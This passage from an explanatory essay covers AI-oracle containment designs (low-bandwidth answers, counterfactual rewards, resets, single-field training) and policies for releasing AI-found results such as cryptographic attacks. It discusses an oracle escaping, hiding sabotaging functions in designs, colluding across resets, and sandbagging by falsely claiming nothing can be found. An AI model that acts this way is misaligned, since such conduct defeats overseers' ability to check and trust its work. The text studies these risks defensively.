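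Bengio and colleagues suggest a different arrangement, in which separate software does any creative work and the predictor estimates whether acting on the result would cause particular harms. If the risk is too high, the system withholds the answer. This suits designs better because the predictor evaluates a pump design instead of producing one. However, Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes and misuse from their safety argument. If the data contain too little about the local rock, even an honest predictor may underestimate the risk that the pump will dry up the wells.

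### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer, but the oracle can only choose answers from a list. People write the list and leave out anything that might help the oracle escape.

For example, the town could list five pumps that its engineers already understand and ask which would deliver the most water. The oracle's choice carries at most 2.3 bits of information. To judge the choice, the town builds the recommended pump and one of the other four, chosen at random, and compares them after a year. The oracle's reward is the difference in how much water the two pumps delivered.

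Suppose the pumps would deliver 100, 95, 90, 80 and 70 litres a second. If the oracle names the best one, the random alternative delivers 83.75 on average, so the expected reward is 16.25. If it names the second best, the expected reward is 10. The oracle therefore gets the highest expected reward by naming the best pump, even though the town never builds all five.

The recommendation must not change which pump is best. If the maintenance crew takes better care of the recommended pump, the oracle could name a worse one and still look right. The town could prevent this by not telling the crew which pump the oracle recommended. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn particularly against questions where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by predicting it, as when a share price rises because everyone hears that it will.

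The list can't include a new design, because nobody has thought of it yet. Operators might try to get one in small pieces. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine people who trust messages of up to 5 bits but want an answer with 1,024 possibilities, which takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for half each, but halves that are harmless separately might be dangerous together. Asking in pieces is safe only if people can check each piece and settle its reward before requesting the next. A megabyte would take 1.6 million 5-bit pieces, almost none of which would mean anything alone.

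Short answers are better suited to finding faults in designs that people already have. One of the winning ideas for this oracle was to have it criticise plans. If the drawings for a pump run to 1,000 pages, the oracle needs only 10 bits to identify the page with the worst fault, and the engineers can look for the fault themselves. A false answer wastes their time but adds nothing to the pump. As with any AI reviewer, though, if they find nothing wrong on that page, that is only weak evidence that the rest is sound.

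### Resetting the oracle

Both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs treat each question as a separate episode, so operators would normally reset the oracle to its original state before asking the next one. The reset erases what the oracle has learned about the people asking and about which of its earlier answers they believed. It also makes it harder for the oracle to spread a plan over several answers, because it has no record of its progress.

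Operators can undo much of this by accident. If they ask for a casing to fit the motor that the oracle designed yesterday, the oracle learns from the question what it answered before. Even without such a hint, a fresh copy might work out what an identical copy would probably have answered. This resembles the silent collusion that worries Yudkowsky, and it would also take a very capable AI.

Resets are also inconvenient for design work. Engineers normally improve a pump by reporting how the last prototype failed, but after a reset they have to give the oracle the whole history again. The more history they supply, the less the reset achieves. Resets make most sense for unrelated questions, such as next summer's water use and the best route for a road.

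### Restricting the oracle to one field

Developers could limit what the oracle knows instead of limiting its answers. An AI trained only on hydraulics might be excellent at designing pumps but know nothing about politics, computer security or the people who read its drawings. That would make it hard for the AI to manipulate those people, or to plan a hidden function whose effect depended on how the town would react.

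Drexler's narrow services have a similar advantage, and Evo 2's developers took a related precaution by leaving viruses that infect humans out of its training data. But it is hard to be sure what an AI doesn't know. Engineering books mention customers, accidents and budgets, and a very capable AI could infer a lot about people from the machines they build. The leading models of 2026 learn from almost every subject, so developers would have to train a separate and perhaps weaker model with limited knowledge.

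The restriction can also make honest errors worse. An oracle that knows only hydraulics can't warn the town about fish, farming or water law. The engineers would have to find those problems themselves or ask other specialists. Some fields are also dangerous on their own. An AI that knew only virology would be less able to persuade people to release it, but its designs might be the most dangerous ones to build without checking.

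### Protection against each kind of harm

| Measure | Hidden function | Honest error | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short answers | Leaves no room for a sabotaged design, but a false "yes" can approve one | No help, and no room for the AI to explain its doubts | Little help if the question is dangerous |
| Questions people could answer themselves | Restricts the AI to options people already had | Limits the damage to a poor choice | Helps if reviewers reject the question |
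| Counterfactual oracle | Removes the motive if the AI cares only about the current question | Rewards accuracy, but only about what the town measures | No help |
| Choosing from a list | Strong protection if people understand every option | Helps if every option is acceptable | Helps if the list's authors mean no harm |
| Resets | Make it harder to spread a plan over several answers | Little help, since the same mistake can recur | No help |
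| One technical field | Makes effects outside the field harder to plan | Often makes it worse | Helps if the field has few dangerous uses |

These measures protect best against hidden functions, because their inventors were mainly worried about an oracle that wanted to escape. Combining them can help. For example, a counterfactual oracle with secret long-term aims could do less harm if it could only choose among five familiar pumps.

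Limiting both the size and kind of answers does much less to prevent misuse. Someone who wants to wreck a dam wants an accurate answer, and an oracle with no aims of its own will give one as readily as it gives the town its water forecast. Only the people who control the oracle can prevent that, by refusing the question or withholding the answer.

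## Who should decide which results are released, and by what rules?

For now, the company that owns an AI usually decides which of its results to release, sometimes after consulting a government. In 2012, when no AI could produce anything worth withholding, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed rules for using an oracle. Companies have since had to make several decisions about releasing results, mostly about code-breaking, and have partly improvised the rules.

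### A better bulldozer and a new world economy

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong and his colleagues advise people to prefer questions whose answers they can check, undo and understand. They also recommend publishing the questions beforehand and asking only those that a large majority supports. Their examples include a better bulldozer and a new world economy.

The bulldozer design fits these rules well. Engineers can build one and compare it with an old model on the same pile of earth. If it works badly, they can stop using it, and a mechanic can take it apart to see how it works. Hardly anyone would object to the question, so a large majority should be easy to get.

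A plan for a new world economy fails almost every test. There is no second world to try it on, and people could not easily go back once they had adapted their jobs, laws and savings to it. They might understand each part without being able to predict what the parts would do together. Russia replaced central planning with markets in the early 1990s, on the advice of human economists. Between 1990 and 1994 the life expectancy of Russian men fell by about six years, and researchers still disagree about how much the reforms contributed. Even a large majority in favour wouldn't settle whether to release the plan, because it could please 90 per cent of people by ruining the other 10 per cent.

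The rules still allow smaller economic questions. A town could ask its oracle for a new way to charge for water, try it in one district for a year, and return to the old rates if people hated it.

Reversibility is a good test for acting on an answer, but not for publishing one, because almost no publication can be reversed, including that of the bulldozer. The town can switch off a pump, but it can't take back drawings that people have already downloaded. People therefore also need a way to judge which irreversible releases are dangerous.

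Publishing the questions is valuable because it lets people object before the oracle answers, but it also shows rivals and criminals where to look. That risk is small for a question about bulldozers but serious for a question about which bank has the weakest security.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom described risks from spreading true information, which can do harm itself or help somebody do harm. He distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the drawings for a weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public that dangerous people had overlooked.

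Announcing a result reveals that it is possible, even if the details stay secret. When the United States dropped atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, it kept most of the engineering secret, but every government learned that such a bomb would work. Similarly, if an AI company announces that its model has found a weakness but refuses to describe it, others still learn that the weakness exists.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information. If the landowner upstream uses accurate pump drawings to drain the river, the drawings were an information hazard. Drawings with a hidden function are a different problem because they endanger the people who trust them. Reviewers following a policy built around information hazards will therefore consider who might misuse a result, but may never check whether the result is what it appears to be.

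### When any one holder can release it

Suppose nine laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe to publish. There is then a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. One publication is enough to release the discovery, however cautious the other laboratories are, and it will tend to come from whichever laboratory most underestimates the danger.

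They suggest that people in this position should give weight to what the group would decide, for instance by discussing the matter, voting or deferring to someone they all accept. The table compares some voting rules and also covers the opposite mistake, keeping a harmless result secret. It assumes each laboratory judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

| Who must agree to a release | Chance that a harmful result gets out | Chance that a harmless result stays secret |
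|---|---|---|
| Any one of the nine | 61% | almost 0 |
| Five of the nine | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Eight of the nine | almost 0 | 23% |
| All nine | almost 0 | 61% |

A simple majority does best if a harmful release and a needless delay are equally bad. The large majority that Armstrong and his colleagues wanted makes sense when a harmful release would be much worse. Real laboratories read the same papers and face the same competitors, so their mistakes won't be independent, and voting will help less than the table suggests.

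A bigger problem is that a vote restrains only those who agreed to take part. A laboratory that thinks it is the only one with the discovery has no reason to call a vote. It also can't safely ask other laboratories whether they have found a way to break a certain code, because they would learn from the question that there may be one.

### HAWK

HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had submitted it for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key by a factor of about 67 million,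 from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>.

Anthropic decided what to publish and when. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, asked academics to help confirm its findings, and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the attack, including code that demonstrates it. The designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours later, according to qtonicquantum, an online newsletter.

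This decision was easy because nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and the public competition was meant to find weak candidates before anyone relied on them. Secrecy might not have lasted anyway. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team had attacked HAWK by another mathematical route with the help of GPT-5.6.

Anthropic ended its account with a harder question: how should researchers react if an AI finds weaknesses in systems already in use? It said that academics, governments and industry would all have to help answer this, and the company needed an answer within months.

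### The lattice papers

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two US standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. One described a quantum attack, found by unreleased Claude models, on the kind of problem that both standards depend on. The other three strengthened the case for a slower alternative.

Anthropic again decided to publish, but it first gave outsiders two weeks to examine the work. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), the company shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government on November 16. Several of those cryptographers belong to a new panel of 21 experts from universities and industry, which published its own assessment on the same day as the papers.

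The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why the attack is important in theory but harmless at present. If engineers scaled up the standards in a certain way, the effort needed to break them would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. At the sizes now in use, however, the attack would take at least 10^301 quantum operations. That makes it far slower than older attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems.

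The panel recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can manage, and combine methods that rest on different mathematics. Three days later NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards. It also told organisations to adopt them faster.

Anthropic published these results so that other researchers could check them. There was little reason to withhold them, since nobody can use the attack and knowing about it gives engineers a reason to prepare alternatives. The panel wanted even more openness, and urged AI companies to report which systems they had tried and failed to break and how much effort they had put into each.

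The private review still had a drawback. By the weekend before publication, rumours were spreading that an AI laboratory had broken widely used encryption, and the few people who had read the drafts could not correct the rumours.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

The rumours had some basis, though not in the lattice papers. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US security agencies said on December 2 that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies added that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

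Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement three days later (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. The companies have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

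Few outsiders can check any of this. The best public confirmation comes from Ollie Whitehouse, technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) had briefed. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery is new and valid and poses no immediate threat.

The announcement still had large effects. The NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their switch to new encryption immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price.

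Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, thinks the secrecy has gone too far. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he complains that the public has to rely on hints from people who may or may not know anything. As he understands it, the cryptographers who do know are sworn to secrecy. He worries that frightened organisations will rush to replace their encryption, which costs more than a planned change and can take down important systems.

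His complaint is persuasive about some of what the government withheld. Keeping the method secret seems right, because nobody needs it to replace old encryption. But the government seems to gain little by not naming the affected systems, since its guidance already tells operators which methods to remove, and experts soon used that list to guess where the weakness lies. The government has contained the data hazard fairly well but released most of the idea, while leaving ordinary users unsure what to do.

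### Releasing something to a few people

A company can also release a result only to people it has reason to trust. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it said it would not offer to the public. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave the model to a closed network of partners so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools.

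Anthropic chose the partners itself. Outsiders could judge its reasons only from the evidence it published, which the research group Epoch AI reviewed in June. Epoch found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but was unsure how much its ability to find them had improved.

Restricting a model is stricter in one way than restricting a design, because it also blocks answers to questions nobody has thought of yet. Restricting a model also gets harder as other models catch up. On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public model of the same class with added safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to The Next Web. Anthropic couldn't practically check the nationality of everyone using a shared service, so it switched off both models worldwide. It called the order disproportionate and said other companies'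 models could do much the same things.

A newer version of Fable is now public, and OpenAI has copied the gradual approach. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but to reserve the strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first.

Biologists have tried a more independent arrangement. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders could miss some AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins, and they developed and deployed improvements. The journal *Science* published the paper without the most sensitive data and code. A nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds that material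 in tiers by how dangerous it is. Researchers who request it must say who they are and why they want it, and experts review each request. The nonprofit can relax the restrictions if the danger passes.

This has a clear advantage over Anthropic's choice of partners, because the organisation that approves requests doesn't sell a competing product. But each approval adds another person who could leak the data. If 200 people have it, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18 per cent.

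### If the AI were the untrusted party

In all these cases, the people deciding mainly worried that somebody would misuse a correct result. They might have needed different checks if they had suspected the AI of trying to deceive them.

The code-breaking results would mostly have been safe even then, partly because they don't give people anything to build. Anyone can also test the attack on HAWK by choosing a random key, hiding it and seeing whether the attack recovers it. The lattice papers came with machine-checked proofs, which a dishonest author can't easily fake.

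An AI's claim that it couldn't do something is much harder to check. Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack on several kinds of lattice system, and the panel counted this, together with the new proofs, as meaningful evidence that some of those systems are secure. The failure to find a better attack is good evidence only if the AI searched hard and reported everything it found.

Such a report can be misleading. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic researchers also asked Claude for a better attack on a weakened version of AES, probably the most studied cipher in the world. Claude at first gave up, saying "there's nothing easy to find". After a few messages telling it to look for something really new, it worked for three days and found the idea behind an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Nothing suggests that Claude was hiding anything, but an AI that wanted to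 protect a weakness could give the same excuse, and no outside panel could tell the difference by reading its report.

The people checking a result may also depend on AI. The panel had only two weeks, so it sensibly used AI models to help optimise the lattice attack and estimate its cost. If the AI that found the attack were untrusted, it would matter a great deal whether the models used for checking were closely related to it.

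Mythos's partners can test the faults it reports, but if it also writes the repairs, they are adding an untrusted AI's code to some of the world's most important software. Choosing trustworthy partners doesn't prevent the AI from hiding a function in that code, and a small network can increase the risk, since fewer people will examine each repair. The access tiers for the DNA data wouldn't prevent hidden functions either, because they only control who receives the data.

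The 2012 rules are better suited to an untrusted AI, because they start with whether people can check and understand the answer. A release policy could settle this question before anyone discusses who should receive the result. Examiners would form their own view of the design before reading the AI's explanation. It would also be wise not to let the AI write the summary that officials read before they decide, although letting it do so will be tempting when the full result runs to thousands of pages.

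Such examinations take longer than most companies will like. Claude needed a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers who weren't cryptography specialists needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Specialists would have been faster, but there are few of them, and the AI can produce more results while they work.

### The NSA, outside auditors and the EU

Companies don't always decide alone which models to release. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime but approves of it, partly because no other federal agency has enough experts to test the strongest models.

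The NSA may soon have a larger part in deciding which results are released. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, cites two people familiar with the matter who say the agency is considering rules that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking results and require security clearances for sensitive work. They also say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have already paused such research at the NSA's request. The NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

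OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make these decisions about encryption. A good argument for this is that elected governments answer to voters, while companies answer mainly to shareholders. But voters can't judge rules they have never seen, and secret review, unlike publishing the questions beforehand, largely hides the rules from them.

Outside auditors could provide a more open check. In September 2026 several AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

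It isn't yet clear whether the auditors will look at how companies release results or only at how they guard their models. An auditor could compare a company's logs with its announcements to see which questions employees asked, what they found, who approved each release and what the company held back. The auditor could do this without making the results public, which is an advantage when a result is dangerous.

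But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, and it approved accounts that concealed huge debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other work auditors could do for their clients and set up a board to inspect the auditors. AI auditing will probably need similar limits and inspections, which voluntary commitments don't provide.

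The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, but people disagree about whether it covers research inside a company. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this exempts the tests in which AI agents escaped during the summer, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026). But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. This duty would have little effect on development if everything before the sale were exempt.

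The dispute matters a lot for a contained AI, because its owner may never put the model on the market. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests that the duties can still apply if the company's internal use of the model is essential to something it sells. A company that sold its AI's pump designs in Europe might fall under the Act, while one that gave away a mathematical proof probably wouldn't. Even if the Act covers the model, its rules for general-purpose models weren't written as a procedure for approving individual designs. The pump would have to meet the ordinary rules for pumps, which weren't written to account for a designer with its own goals.

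### The case against strict rules

Strict release rules would keep some very beneficial results from people. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody could explain how it worked until 1971. If governments had insisted on understanding every drug before allowing it, patients would have waited 72 years for aspirin.

Delaying a release can lead to more deaths than the danger it guards against. Suppose an AI designs a drug that would save 10,000 lives a year, and a special review holds it up for two years. The delay leads to 20,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented. To justify that, the review would have to prevent at least as much harm on average, for example by removing a 1 per cent chance of two million deaths. A risk that large seems far too pessimistic for an ordinary drug, since doctors would usually notice a problem long before so many people had died. For a virus that can spread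 by itself, a two-year review might be too short. This is a strong argument against applying one strict rule to every design, but not against strict rules for a few kinds of design.

Delaying release can also hurt the people secrecy is supposed to protect. Attackers can record encrypted messages today and try to decode them later, so every month without a warning adds to what they might eventually read. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that testing encryption makes it stronger, and that slowing honest research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

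Withholding results also gives power to whoever holds them. The NSA protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, so if it saw a new weakness first, it could exploit it before anyone else could repair it. The US government has a process for weighing secrecy against safety when it learns of a flaw, but Soghoian argues that the process is biased towards secrecy.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned officials about powerful models that anyone can download. They may well be right, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. If only a few companies are allowed to hold the best drug designs or know which software is vulnerable, everyone else has to accept their prices and trust their judgment.

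Independent bodies like the one that holds the DNA data would reduce this problem, though somebody would still have to choose their experts. A company could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that would let outsiders confirm it has a result while the result and the method stay secret. But rivals would still learn that there was something to find. Google kept a quantum computing breakthrough secret to prevent misuse, but this backfired, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

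The most practical objection to withholding any result is that rivals may find it too. Two companies separately found the weaknesses in current encryption, and two teams attacked HAWK by different routes. Suppose five other groups each have a 5 per cent chance of making the same discovery in any month. The chance that none of them has made it is about 21 per cent after six months and about 5 per cent after a year. Some may publish it at once, and others may use it quietly.

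Secrecy is still useful if people use the time well. Six months may be enough to repair a widely used program, and the companies that found the encryption weaknesses are giving themselves until mid-2027 to change their own systems. But the delay helps little if the people who need to make repairs don't know about it. Some biological designs can't be countered by any repair, and for those, delay may be the only protection. A company that withholds a result should therefore decide at the start what has to be done before the secret gets out, who needs to know enough to do it, and when somebody outside the company will review the decision.
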